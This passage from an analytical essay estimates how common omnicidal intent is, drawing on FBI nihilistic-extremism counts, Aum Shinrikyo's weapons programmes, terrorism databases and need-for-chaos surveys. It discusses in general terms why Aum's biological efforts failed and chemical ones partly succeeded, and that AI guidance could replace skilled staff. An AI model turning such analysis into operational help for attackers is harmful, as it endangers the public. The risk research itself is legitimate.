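Two other cases suggest that the shared-ideology argument is weaker than it looks. At Jonestown, obedience to a leader was enough to make parents and nurses poison children, whatever they privately believed. Bartkus apparently had help. In June 2025 federal agents arrested Daniel Park, a man from Washington State, and accused him of sending Bartkus material for the bomb. Investigators said the two had met in online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation. Park died in custody before trial, so no court tested the accusation. If it was true, two people with an extremely rare belief found each other without a sect, a preacher or a common acquaintance. The arithmetic above assumes that people with the wish can meet only through their social circle, but they can also meet on a forum devoted to the subject.

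Omnicidal groups should still be rarer than omnicidal individuals, since every group contains several such individuals and most never look for partners. The known cases fit this, but there are too few to show how much rarer groups are.

### Nihilistic violence in the FBI's figures

Since 2025 the FBI has used the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence that, by its definition, seems very close to a wish for general destruction. Patel, the bureau's director, defined it in testimony to the US Senate as threats or violence for political, social or religious goals that stem mainly from hatred of society at large and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. He ranked it, with anarchist violence, as the greatest domestic extremist threat.

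The number of cases is large and rising. In September 2025 the FBI had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations of all kinds (Phillips, 2025, *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*), and Patel said that "a large chunk" of them concerned nihilistic extremism. In November 2026 the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told a House committee that there were more than 1,474 nihilistic cases alone. IANS's *US* (2026), a news agency report on the hearing, puts the rise during the year at about 85 percent, which implies about 800 cases at the start of 2026.

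*Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), by NCITE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska Omaha, cites a lower figure, an FBI count of more than 350 investigations in December 2025 connected to 764 and other nihilistic groups. 764 is an online network whose members befriend children, blackmail them and push them into harming themselves or others. The two figures probably measure different things, with the lower one covering only cases tied to known networks. Part of the increase may also be because the FBI recently created the category and has since set up a dedicated unit to investigate it, which would lead it to find more cases even if behaviour stayed the same.

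The FBI has not published how many of these cases involve a real wish for general destruction. Its definition suggests that nearly all of them do. But according to IANS, the FBI's Boston office warned in February 2026 that some people in the 764 networks act for sexual gratification, status or a sense of belonging, and that investigators have to judge each person's motive separately. The networks mostly abuse individual children, typically aged 10 to 17. This is a grave crime, but people can commit it without wanting humanity destroyed.

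Some groups on the edge of this scene do profess this view. Lawfare describes followers of one, No Lives Matter, as seeking the collapse of society and total annihilation, unlike older neo-Nazi networks, which hope to build a racially pure state on the ruins. Lawfare also groups the Palm Springs bombing with two school shootings, at Abundant Life Christian School in Wisconsin in December 2024 and at Antioch High School in Tennessee in January 2025. A document attributed to the fifteen-year-old attacker in Wisconsin was titled *War Against Humanity*. She killed two people at her own school and then herself. Auvinen, in Finland, had likewise declared humanity his enemy and attacked his own school.

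According to another article in Lawfare, such attackers are often suicidal. Its examples include a twelve-year-old arsonist who belonged to a 764 subgroup called "Suicide Hill" and a fourteen-year-old who planned to die at the end of an attack on a shopping mall. This is an important difference from ordinary terrorists, because people who intend to die lack the wish to survive that restrains most states and political movements. Most suicidal people, however, have no wish to hurt anyone else.

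There are about four pending cases per million Americans. If a quarter of them involved a sincere wish to see civilisation destroyed, the rate would be about one per million, which happens to match Bostrom's guess for the apocalyptic residual. If one in a hundred did, the rate would be about one in 23 million. The FBI has released nothing to suggest which share is more likely. Many of the suspects are teenagers, whose wishes may not last, so the open cases may include people who have already lost interest.

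### From a list of names to a rate

The philosopher Simon Knutsson objected that Torres's survey omits people who want everyone dead but have not said so, and people whose moral views imply that killing everyone would be right but who have never drawn that conclusion in public. The same objection applies to every list of this kind. Anyone with a serious plan has good reason to keep quiet, since a manifesto would attract the police and serve no purpose if the plan succeeded, so the most careful planners are the least likely to be listed.

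Lists also contain people who probably should not be there. Anyone can write that humanity is a cancer, and people do it to shock, to recruit followers or to express despair. Linkola lived to 87 and harmed nobody. A list that includes both him and Kaczynski puts a man who expressed a wish in the same category as one who carried out bombings over seventeen years. Including boasters makes the count too high and missing silent people makes it too low, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because the number of boasters can't exceed the length of the list, while the number of silent people could be anything from a few to many thousands.

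Researchers sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population, such as drug users, by comparing two independently compiled lists. If the second list contains half of the names on the first, it probably contains about half of the whole population. The method fails here because the available lists are not independent. Ellison's militia and the Gaia Liberation Front appear both in Torres's work and in Kallenborn and Ackerman's, but these authors draw on the same literature, in which a few notorious cases recur. The overlap therefore reflects how well known those cases are and is not evidence that few others exist.

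The lists also have no denominator. Torres looked for individuals wherever they could be found, across several decades and without a defined population, so researchers can't tell whether they came from among millions of people or billions. The known cases are heavily American, with a surprising number from Finland, and this probably depends on which countries' newspapers, court files and websites researchers can read. Even a list of a hundred sincere cases could mean that one person in a million has the wish and about one in eighty of them has been found, or that the rate is close to one in 80 million and nearly all of them have been found.

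## Aum Shinrikyo: what the sect wanted and how far it got

Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other apocalyptic sect on record to combining a wish for mass destruction with the means to cause it. Researchers know an unusual amount about its leaders' thinking because several of them agreed to interviews years later. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, draws on 25 interviews with six members and about thirty letters and documents. The doctor Tomomasa Nakagawa and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya together gave 20 of the interviews. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, gave none, and the head of its biological programme refused.

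### From yoga studio to nerve gas

Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he started a yoga group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. A magazine photograph that seemed to show him levitating brought in many more. The sect had about 1,300 members in 1987, when it took the name Aum Shinrikyo, and about 4,000 at the end of 1989. Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995.

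Aum Shinrikyo had more followers in Russia than in Japan. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report on the sect, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), puts its worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000 and its assets at about a billion dollars. The sect made money from computer shops, noodle restaurants and selling the blood and bathwater of its leader, Shoko Asahara. Members who renounced the world also gave it everything they owned.

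Asahara at first taught non-violence. He predicted a worldwide catastrophe but said that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could prevent it. The sect had just 117 of them at the end of 1988, and by then he was speaking of saving only its own members. In April 1989 he taught that an enlightened person may kill someone burdened with bad karma, because death would spare the victim a worse rebirth. In February his followers had already strangled a member who wanted to leave and knew that the leaders had concealed an accidental death. In November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

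The sect put up 25 candidates in the parliamentary election of February 1990. Asahara received 1,783 votes out of about half a million, and the campaign cost about seven million dollars. Bleek thinks this defeat caused the sect to shift from wanting to survive the apocalypse to wanting to start it. In the CNAS interviews, however, the sect's spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, recalled that Asahara had already resolved in 1989 to hasten Armageddon and treated the election as a test. If the voters rejected him, he would take it as a divine sign to go ahead with the destruction.

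That spring Asahara ordered his lieutenants to obtain botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce. Between March and July 1990 members sprayed what they believed was the toxin 20 to 40 times in and around Tokyo. Their targets included parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect realised there had been an attack. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo and later from trucks, again without harming anyone as far as investigators know.

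The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. Asahara's lieutenants planned to make 70 tonnes of it and built a factory that international inspectors later estimated had cost 30 million dollars. The factory never produced any, but Tsuchiya made smaller amounts in a laboratory. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who seemed likely to rule against the sect in a land dispute. The judges survived, but eight other people died. Danzig and colleagues count 200 injured, while *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) gives 600.

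On 20 March 1995 five members, each with a getaway driver, released sarin on Tokyo subway trains that ran close to police headquarters. Thirteen people died. The official count of the injured is more than 6,000, but most were counted because they sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. The leaders had planned the attack two days earlier, after learning that the police were about to raid them. They used a weak, hurriedly made batch because they had destroyed their better sarin that winter for fear of discovery.

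Police arrested about 400 members in the following months. Japanese courts sentenced Asahara and twelve followers to death, and the state hanged all thirteen in July 2018.

### War, rule or extinction

Asahara's teaching and the sect's conduct give some support to three different aims.

| Possible aim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Asahara came to teach that outsiders were not worth saving; a lieutenant's papers asked the price of a nuclear warhead | Members expected to survive, fitted air filters in their buildings and talked of an underwater city for after the war |
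| Provoking a final war | Asahara resolved to hasten Armageddon; the sect planned to make 70 tonnes of sarin | Most of its chemical attacks were aimed at particular enemies |
| Ruling Japan | The sect ran for parliament, set up its own ministries and in 1994 declared a government with Asahara as "sacred ruler" | Its conventional forces amounted to a helicopter and some rifles |

The case that Aum sought omnicide is the weakest, because Asahara evidently wanted his followers to outlive everyone else. While members were preparing to spray Tokyo in 1990, he urged everyone in the sect to attend a seminar on Ishigaki, an island in the far south of Japan, to escape a coming disaster. About a thousand people went.

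The interviews are consistent with Aum wanting both war and political rule. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the subway attack was probably meant to cause a catastrophe that would confirm Asahara's prophecies and give the sect an opening to seize the state. The staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations similarly found that the leaders were willing to kill hundreds of thousands of people if the sect would emerge as the supreme power in Japan. Aum therefore sought both mass destruction and illegitimate total power, and anyone counting the two groups separately would have to include it in both or choose one.

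Asahara may have been less consistent than these aims suggest. Nakagawa told the interviewers that everything depended on Asahara's mood and that there was no logical reason for the return to weapons in 1992. Danzig and colleagues also found no strategy behind the choice of weapons. Most of the men involved had loved science fiction since childhood, and they moved from one project to the next as new ones caught their interest.

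Many of the attacks also had an ordinary criminal purpose. Of the twelve chemical attacks Nakagawa listed, ten were aimed at particular people, including a rival religious leader, a journalist, a lawyer and an 83-year-old man who had sheltered runaway members. The other two, the subway attack and a later attempt with cyanide, were aimed at crowds. The 1990 sprayings are better evidence that the sect wanted to kill large numbers of people, because no police raid or lawsuit explains them.

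### How many people knew

Aum counts as a single malicious principal, but Asahara needed helpers, and only a small fraction of the members knowingly helped him. Bleek estimates that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes, including the assassinations and the release of chemical and biological agents. That is about one in 800 of the Japanese members.

Several hundred people outside this core did part of the work. About a hundred members built or ran the sarin factory, more than a hundred made parts for rifles, and the sect's science ministry had over 300 staff. Many of them probably did not know what the work was for. Leaders told members that enemies were attacking the sect with poison gas and that it had to defend itself. Tsuchiya said that he made his first sarin believing the sect needed a sample to recognise such an attack. Defendants have a motive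 to say this, although Danzig and colleagues note that the men they interviewed, long after their trials had ended, often admitted their responsibility.

Asahara never asked most members to kill, so the figure of one in 800 does not measure how many would have agreed. Very few of those he did ask refused. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that any leader balked at moving from murdering individuals to attacking crowds. Asahara had chosen these people for their devotion, so their willingness is weak evidence about the other members and even weaker evidence about the public.

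Six leaders formed the core of Aum's scientific group: a physicist, a telecommunications engineer, a civil engineer, a virologist, a chemist and a doctor. Asahara had not chosen them for violence. All had joined by 1989, before the weapons programmes began, and mostly in search of spiritual experience. Tsuchiya, the chemist, had felt himself leave his body while looking at a photograph of Asahara. The sect advertised in books and magazines and recruited through yoga classes and university lectures. Later it also sought out people with useful skills. Former members told the Senate staff that it had recruited about a hundred serving or former soldiers, though Japan's military admitted to only twenty.

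Several methods kept the inner circle obedient. Monks and nuns gave up their families as well as their property, so they had little to go back to. They competed for rank, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Sect Uses Pain to Impel Faith*, many bought expensive "sacred goods" to rise. One of the killers testified that Asahara always assigned each crime to several people, who watched each other and each assumed someone else would object if it was wrong. After the first murder, anyone who left risked prison or death.

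Nakagawa became anxious and depressed after he took part in killing the Sakamoto family. Asahara had him confined for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with recorded sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa said he came out trusting Asahara. When asked whether any later violence had troubled him, he said that unfortunately it had not.

This history weakens Kallenborn and Ackerman's case that destructive groups should be rare because their members would need a shared ideology of destruction. Asahara gathered followers around a peaceful teaching, then changed it and kept the most obedient close to him, so he did not need to find people who already held such an ideology.

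### Failure and persistence

The biological programme failed at almost every stage. Its head, Seiichi Endo, had trained as a virologist but was working with two species of bacteria, which require different practical skills. He probably never had a dangerous strain of either. The sect produced large quantities of material without confirming that it was harmful, and its home-made sprayers leaked and broke down.

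Danzig and colleagues trace much of this to secrecy and rank. The leaders would not bring in outside experts, so they gave each task to whichever trusted believer seemed closest to qualified. Endo's religious standing protected his programme from criticism, and he could always blame the sprayers. Tsuchiya was a much better scientist but had too little rank to overrule his superiors when they made mistakes.

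The same authors think chemical weapons were more within the sect's reach than biological weapons, for reasons that would apply to other groups too. Trained chemists can learn more of what they need from written sources, whereas growing microbes takes experience that books do not supply. Chemists can also find out sooner whether they have made what they intended, and many of their materials have ordinary commercial uses.

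Scholars draw different lessons from the failure. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that if a rich and highly motivated group could not carry out a mass killing with biological weapons, doing so must be harder than many had claimed. The article *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* likewise stresses that the sect failed completely after spending a great deal of time and money. Danzig and colleagues emphasize the sect's ability to learn more. It replaced one bacterium with another, then turned to chemical weapons, and its second sarin truck worked after the first had caught fire.

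These authors disagree about the sect's capability, but its persistence through failure is good evidence of its intent. The sect pursued these weapons for five years, with a break after October 1990, despite dozens of failed attacks and several accidents that endangered its own members. The experts in Righetti's survey expected very few would-be attackers to persist for even one year. Members attempted cyanide attacks in April and May 1995, while the police were hunting them.

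An earlier sect gave up much sooner than Aum. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella to keep voters at home during a county election, and 751 people fell ill. Zanders notes that they stopped once they saw that the plot would not change the result. Changing it was their only reason for the poisoning. Asahara's aims were so broad that no single failure could make them pointless.

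Asahara's position also helped him persist. He had money, staff who would not contradict him, and subordinates who exaggerated their progress. A lone attacker who failed 20 times would have to face those failures and pay for the next attempt himself.

Even with an exact history, the number of attacks the sect made depends on how they are counted. Nakagawa pointed out that the sprayings of 1990 could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or, because the liquid was harmless, as none. A count of only the attacks with victims would have missed them, although Asahara's intent was at least as murderous in 1990 as in 1995.

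### What can be inferred from one sect

When the CNAS study came out, Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette. Cults follow bizarre and sterile ideas, he said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), "and then one of those chambers turns out to be loaded." Estimating how often a sect turns out to be dangerous would require a reliable count of apocalyptic sects, which nobody has.

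If a thousand sects had existed in recent decades and only Aum had attempted mass killing of outsiders on this scale, the best estimate of a sect's chance of doing so would be one in a thousand. But a single case is weak evidence, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 180 to one in 40,000. If the number of sects could be as low as 100 or as high as 10,000, the range becomes a hundred times wider.

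Zanders wrote in 1999 that Aum was the only organisation known to have tried to acquire and use military chemical or biological agents on a large scale. Islamic State later made and used mustard agent in Iraq and Syria, but it was an army that governed territory. No other sect is known to have had a programme like Aum's.

Chance could easily explain the lack of further cases since 1995. One case between 1970 and 1995 suggests a rate of about one every 25 years. At that rate, there would be a 29 percent probability of no case in the 31 years since.

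Better policing may also have helped. The Japanese police of the early 1990s were remarkably passive, and Danzig and colleagues think that a factory like Aum's would be more likely to be noticed today. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency still inspects the sect's successor groups, whose members refused to answer inspectors' questions in 2021. But if surveillance were the main reason for the lack of similar groups elsewhere, court records should contain a number of foiled plots on a similar scale, and hardly any are known.

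Some plots might be prevented without anyone recognising them. In October 1990 police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase, without knowing that the sect was preparing to make chemical weapons on the land. The leaders thought a raid was coming, dismantled their equipment and did not resume the biological programme until 1992. If they had given up for good, the public record would show only a property fraud by an eccentric sect.

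No other sect is known to have copied Aum's attack, although it was famous worldwide. Even a group of Aum's Russian followers, arrested in 2001, had a different plan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they intended to set off bombs in Tokyo as part of a scheme to free Asahara from jail. Aum's example may have discouraged as many people as it inspired, since the sect spent a fortune on its weapons, its two sarin attacks on populated areas killed about twenty people, and its leader was hanged.

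Aum's uniqueness is also weaker evidence that few people share its intent than that few combine that intent with its advantages. Asahara could not have made any of the weapons himself. He had about a billion dollars, obedient scientists and little police scrutiny, and he still killed far fewer people than he hoped to. A leader with the same wish and none of these advantages would probably have left no evidence of it except some alarming sermons.

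## What counts of terrorist attacks say about the number of willing attackers

Nobody knows how many apocalyptic sects there have been, but researchers have counted terrorist attacks for decades and can calculate the number per person. The best-known list, START's Global Terrorism Database, includes more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. The version Our World in Data (2026) uses ends in 2020.

The database records an average of roughly 10,500 attacks a year worldwide from 2010 to 2019, or about one for every 700,000 people. For Western countries (the European Union, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the rate is about one a year for every 3 million people. The worldwide total varied widely over the decade, with about 17,000 attacks in 2014 and 8,500 in 2019, according to Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site.

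The same division for smaller groups gives rates that differ more than 600-fold.

| Group | Attacks a year per million members |
|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | About 60 |
| Northern Irish unionists; British and American Muslims with radical views | Low tens |
| All American Muslims | 1.7 |
| World population | 1.4 |
| All British Muslims; the British left and right; British and American vegans; Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified | Below 1 |
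| Western population | 0.3 |
| Democrats who think political violence is sometimes justified; American opponents of abortion; British and American environmentalists | Below 0.1 |

Much of this spread depends on the choice of denominator. Counting all Irish nationalists, rather than only those in Northern Ireland, would lower the highest rate. The figure for environmentalists includes attacks by animal rights groups, so the true rate is probably even lower. Some group sizes come from a single survey, and the groups are not a random sample of movements. Even so, approving of violence is a poor predictor of committing it. Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified carry out fewer attacks per person than the world's population.

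### Attacks are not attackers

One person can commit many attacks, as Kaczynski did with 16 bombs, and one attack can involve hundreds of fighters. START's *Overview* (2017) counts more than 13,400 attacks in 2016, in which more than 11,600 perpetrators died. Many other attackers must have survived, and some probably took part in several attacks.

The number of malicious principals is much smaller than either figure. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) attributes almost 17 percent of the attacks in 2025, about 500, to Islamic State and its affiliates. Four organisations caused 70 percent of the deaths. In the West, the number of attacks is closer to the number of attackers, because people acting alone carried out 93 percent of the fatal attacks of the past five years.

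Attack counts also miss most of the people the police stop. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025, security services foiled 68 percent of plots by adults and 97 percent of plots involving a minor. About one in three adult plots therefore went ahead, compared with about one in 33 plots involving minors.

### The newest counts

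The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025, 22 percent fewer than in 2024, and 5,582 deaths, 28 percent fewer. That is one attack for every 2.8 million people, a quarter of the rate for the 2010s. Most of the difference from the 2010s probably comes from the change of database, because the institute uses a commercial one, TerrorismTracker, that records far fewer attacks than the one used for the earlier rate. The dataset behind the institute's *Global Terrorism Index* holds about 66,000 incidents since 2007, or some 3,400 a year, so 2025 had only slightly fewer attacks than average.

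The measured rate of terrorism in the United States depends heavily on the definition used. START's *June News* reports 2,976 crimes of terrorism and targeted violence from 2023 to 2025, about one a year for every 340,000 Americans. Only 26 percent of them killed or injured a victim. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 13 American terrorist attacks in 2025, or one for every 26 million people. An estimate of intent based on "the rate of terrorism" could therefore be wrong by a factor of 75 even before any assumption about motives.

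### From all attacks to unlimited killing

Most terrorist attacks are far from attempts at mass destruction. The New York Times' *How Many Die in a Typical Terror Attack?* (2016) found that more than half of the 140,000 attacks then in the Global Terrorism Database killed nobody. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) calculated that the 3.5 percent of attacks that killed 21 or more people caused half of all deaths.

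Attacks that kill more than 100 people are rarer still. HSToday reported that START counted 176 occasions between 1970 and 2014 when terrorists killed that many in one country on one day. The first was an arson attack on an Iranian cinema in 1978. From then until 2013 there were an average of 4.2 a year, and in 2014 there were 26. In 2025 three attacks killed 100 or more, all in Burkina Faso. The jihadist group JNIM claimed two of them and was probably responsible for the third. Two of the three were on military positions, so even these are weak evidence of a wish to kill without limit.

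Interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons might be a better sign of such a wish. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced POICN, START's database of non-state CBRN incidents, which then had 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes its successor, which has 593 events through 2024, from early plots to actual use. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. At least 65 killed someone, and the known deaths over 35 years total 546, about a tenth of the deaths from all terrorism in 2025 alone.

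More than four fifths of the CBRN attacks used chemicals, so most of the attackers were not trying to cause a plague. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place in or around an active insurgency. Only 28 used a biological agent, and since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has involved a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. Binder attributes 70 attacks to Islamists, 56 to ethnic nationalists, 27 to cults and two to environmentalists. The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

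POICN may leave out some of the most relevant people. It excluded incidents with criminal or purely personal motives, as the defence website War on the Rocks noted, and Torres expects private grievances to be the largest source of potential world-destroyers. START has since begun a separate list of criminal cases. It also keeps a database of individual perpetrators, in which 12 people each carried out plots that killed five or more people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives.

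No database records which attackers meant to kill without limit, so the final stage requires judgement. For 1990 to 2024, the count might range from one case on a strict reading, Aum Shinrikyo, to five on a generous reading that includes al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax.

| Stage | Period | Events a year | People per yearly event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 2010–2019 | About 10,500 | 700,000 |
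| Deadly attacks | 1968–2007 | About 330 | 15 million |
| More than 100 killed | 1978–2013 | 4.2 | 1.4 billion |
| CBRN plots and attacks | 1990–2024 | 17 | 400 million |
| CBRN attacks and attempts | 1990–2024 | 8 | 840 million |
| Attempts to kill without limit (judgement) | 1990–2024 | 0.03–0.14 | 50–240 billion |

The rows come from different databases and periods, so they are only roughly comparable. They also sort attacks by result or weapon, not by what the attacker wanted. Bartkus wanted all life to end, but his bomb killed nobody else, so his attack would be excluded at the second stage. The last row counts serious programmes of mass killing and misses people who have the same wish but use a gun or a home-made bomb.

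### The heavy tail of deaths per attack

The few largest terrorist attacks kill far more people than the average attack. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* lists 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. They killed about four people on average, but the largest killed 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001. If deaths per attack varied as people's heights do, an attack that size would be practically impossible.

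Deaths per attack approximately follow a power law. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They found that above ten deaths, the number of attacks killing at least *x* people falls roughly as *x* to the power −1.4, so each tenfold increase in *x* makes such attacks about 25 times as rare.

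They then asked whether the September 11th attacks were a freak event. They removed those attacks from the data, drew many random samples from the rest, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each sample, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11th over the forty years. It was 11 to 35 percent, depending on the type of curve. A rough check with the earlier paper's figures gives a similar result. That paper's data include 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths. Under its power law, the expected number with 2,749 or more deaths is about 0.3, which means a 26 percent chance of at least one.

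*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends the curve to human extinction for biological and chemical attacks, using a model it calls "naive". The model assumes that attacks ten times as large are about a third as common, which puts the chance that an attack kills more than five billion people at 0.000014. If there is one attack a year and one in ten attacks that deadly leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about one in 700,000.

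Extending the steeper curve for all terrorism to five billion deaths gives a yearly chance of roughly one in 50 billion, almost a million times lower than the naive model's figure for the same death toll. A modest difference in slope produces this large gap because the extrapolation goes so far beyond the data. The observed tail runs from about a dozen deaths to about 3,000, and five billion is more than a million times that upper end. Clauset and Woodard could not statistically rule out two other types of curve even within the observed range, and these would diverge much further outside it.

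The flatter slope may also be misleading. The naive model's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is Aum's subway attack, which killed 13 people and, by the official count, injured thousands. A curve fitted to casualties that include the injured will overstate how often attacks kill over 1,000 people.

A bomb kills people near it, and making it ten times as deadly takes more explosive or a bigger crowd. A contagious virus, however, could keep killing without further effort by the attacker, or could die out after a few infections. Records of bombings and shootings don't show which would happen. They also don't show whether attackers would choose to kill on a much larger scale, since the toll of an attack depends on means and luck as well as intent.

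### The case for a very small number

Sceptics point out that most terrorists have aims they can achieve only if people survive. The IRA, for example, wanted a united Ireland, and al-Qaeda wanted power over Muslim countries. Even very violent groups limit their killing when it suits them. In Burkina Faso, civilian deaths from terrorism fell from 996 in 2024 to 157 in 2025, while police and military deaths rose from 419 to 643. The Institute for Economics & Peace explains that jihadists in the region are trying to win over the population and consolidate territory.

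The history of forecasts also supports the sceptics. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, Leitenberg (2018) recalls that after Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, several prominent Americans, the best known being the political scientist Graham Allison, predicted a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years, but no such attack came. Senator Richard Lugar and Gary Ackerman, later co-author of *Existential Terrorism*, published surveys of what experts expected.

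Leitenberg thinks the official assessments were wrong to assume that terrorists would have a high-quality weapon without asking who could make one. Al-Qaeda gave its biological work to a former medical technician and never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax. An insurgent network in Iraq hired two chemists to make nerve agent and mustard gas, but both failed. Islamic State made small amounts of poor-quality mustard agent in 2015. Leitenberg also knows of no staff, technology or materials that reached terrorists from state programmes. Small amounts of Soviet reactor fuel leaked out, but Western intelligence agencies bought them.

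These failures are stronger evidence about skill than about intent. Al-Qaeda paid a microbiologist to look for a lethal strain, which is hard to explain unless its leaders wanted to use one. But Leitenberg has some evidence that few groups were interested. Around 2008, two American officials said privately that several terrorist groups were seeking biological weapons. Ten years later he knew of none that had emerged, and could name no group of concern except al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

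The psychologist Steven Pinker infers from the scarcity of attacks that very few people want to cause as much harm as they can, and that fewer still also have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. One person with a car could kill dozens of people, and another who poisoned products in a pharmacy could cause a hugely expensive recall, but hardly anyone does either.

The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees with Steven Pinker, and the two have a bet. They describe it in their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees wagered that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the $400 bet in 2017. Natural pandemics did not count, so the result depends on whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. In January 2021 they agreed to wait for better evidence, and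 in June they thought the bet might never be settled.

Rees could win the bet through a laboratory accident, so a win would not show that Pinker was wrong about intent. Their disagreement about intent is narrower than the bet suggests. Rees's "real nightmare" is a deranged loner with biological expertise who thinks there are too many people, and he argues that even one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide. Pinker replies that lone geniuses rarely succeed at such things and that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to derail complicated plots. Even if Pinker is right that would-be attackers are extremely rare, Rees could still be right to worry if enough people gain the means.

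Pinker's argument works best for ordinary mass murder. Almost every Western adult can get a car or a knife, so the low rate of attacks is good evidence that few are willing to kill strangers for a cause in the near future. It is weaker evidence about people who want everyone dead, because driving into a crowd would do almost nothing to achieve that goal. Some of them, like Harris, attack anyway, but others may do nothing until they see a method that could work.

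### What attackers would do with better means

Past attackers could use only the weapons they could get. *Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* argues that their reliance on simple methods does not show that future attackers will also rely on them, since the knowledge and equipment for advanced methods are spreading. Someone who wants to harm a large part of a population might prefer a contagious virus to anthrax, even at the risk of dying from the virus.

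START's records of abandoned plots support this reply. At least 12 of 32 abandoned CBRN plots led to a plot with conventional weapons. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 planned a chemical attack, switched to a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to chemicals when the bomb plot failed. A British couple switched from ricin to explosives in 2016. Binder thinks many successful bombers and gunmen may have first considered a CBRN weapon, though nobody has shown this. If they did, statistics on completed attacks understate the demand for such weapons, because they count only the weapons that attackers ended up using.

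Leitenberg doubted that the spread of biotechnology would help terrorists much, and expected them to keep starting with basic methods and carrying them out badly, at least until they recruited people able to use advanced ones. That exception is now the important part of the argument. Leitenberg held that a biological attack requires a dangerous pathogen and competent staff, and an AI system that could guide an amateur through the work would largely make up for a lack of competent staff.

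However, a group can be willing to change weapons without being willing to kill everyone. Islamic State had a city, a large income and a working chemical programme, and it used its mustard agent on the battlefield. With better weapons, many political terrorists would probably kill more people, but stop short of destroying the population they hope to rule.

Nobody has measured what share of attackers would kill without limit. Of roughly 200,000 recorded attacks, one to five were attempts at unlimited killing, or between one in 200,000 and one in 40,000, and the people who made them had poor means. If better means raised the share to one in 10,000, there would be about one such attempt a year at the 2010s pace of attacks.

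## What surveys and personality tests say about destructive wishes

Surveys can reach some of the people whom attack counts leave out because they have destructive wishes but never act on them. About one in seven Americans agrees that society should be burned to the ground. In an international study, one in six respondents wanted to make some people suffer even if doing so had terrible consequences for themselves.

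### The need for chaos

The best-known measure comes from *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023), which defines a need for chaos as a wish to destroy the established order so that something new can begin. Respondents rate seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some concern institutions, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". Others concern destruction in general, such as getting a kick out of natural disasters abroad or sometimes feeling like destroying beautiful things. One statement comes close to a wish for mass death, as it describes fantasising about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity and lets a small group start again.

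The three researchers ran eight surveys with 10,921 Americans between 2018 and 2022. In the first, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most people rejected most of the statements. People with higher scores were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, including those of their own party. Willingness to share was higher by about a tenth of the scale for each standard deviation increase in the score. High scorers wanted to use the rumours to mobilise people against groups they disliked and to amuse their friends. They were no more likely than others to choose rumours because they thought them true.

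High scores were most common among people who craved status and felt lonely or looked down on. Petersen and colleagues conclude that such people want to upset the social order because they expect to gain status in the disorder that follows. If so, they need other people to survive and look up to them, so they resemble people who seek power more than people who want to kill everyone.

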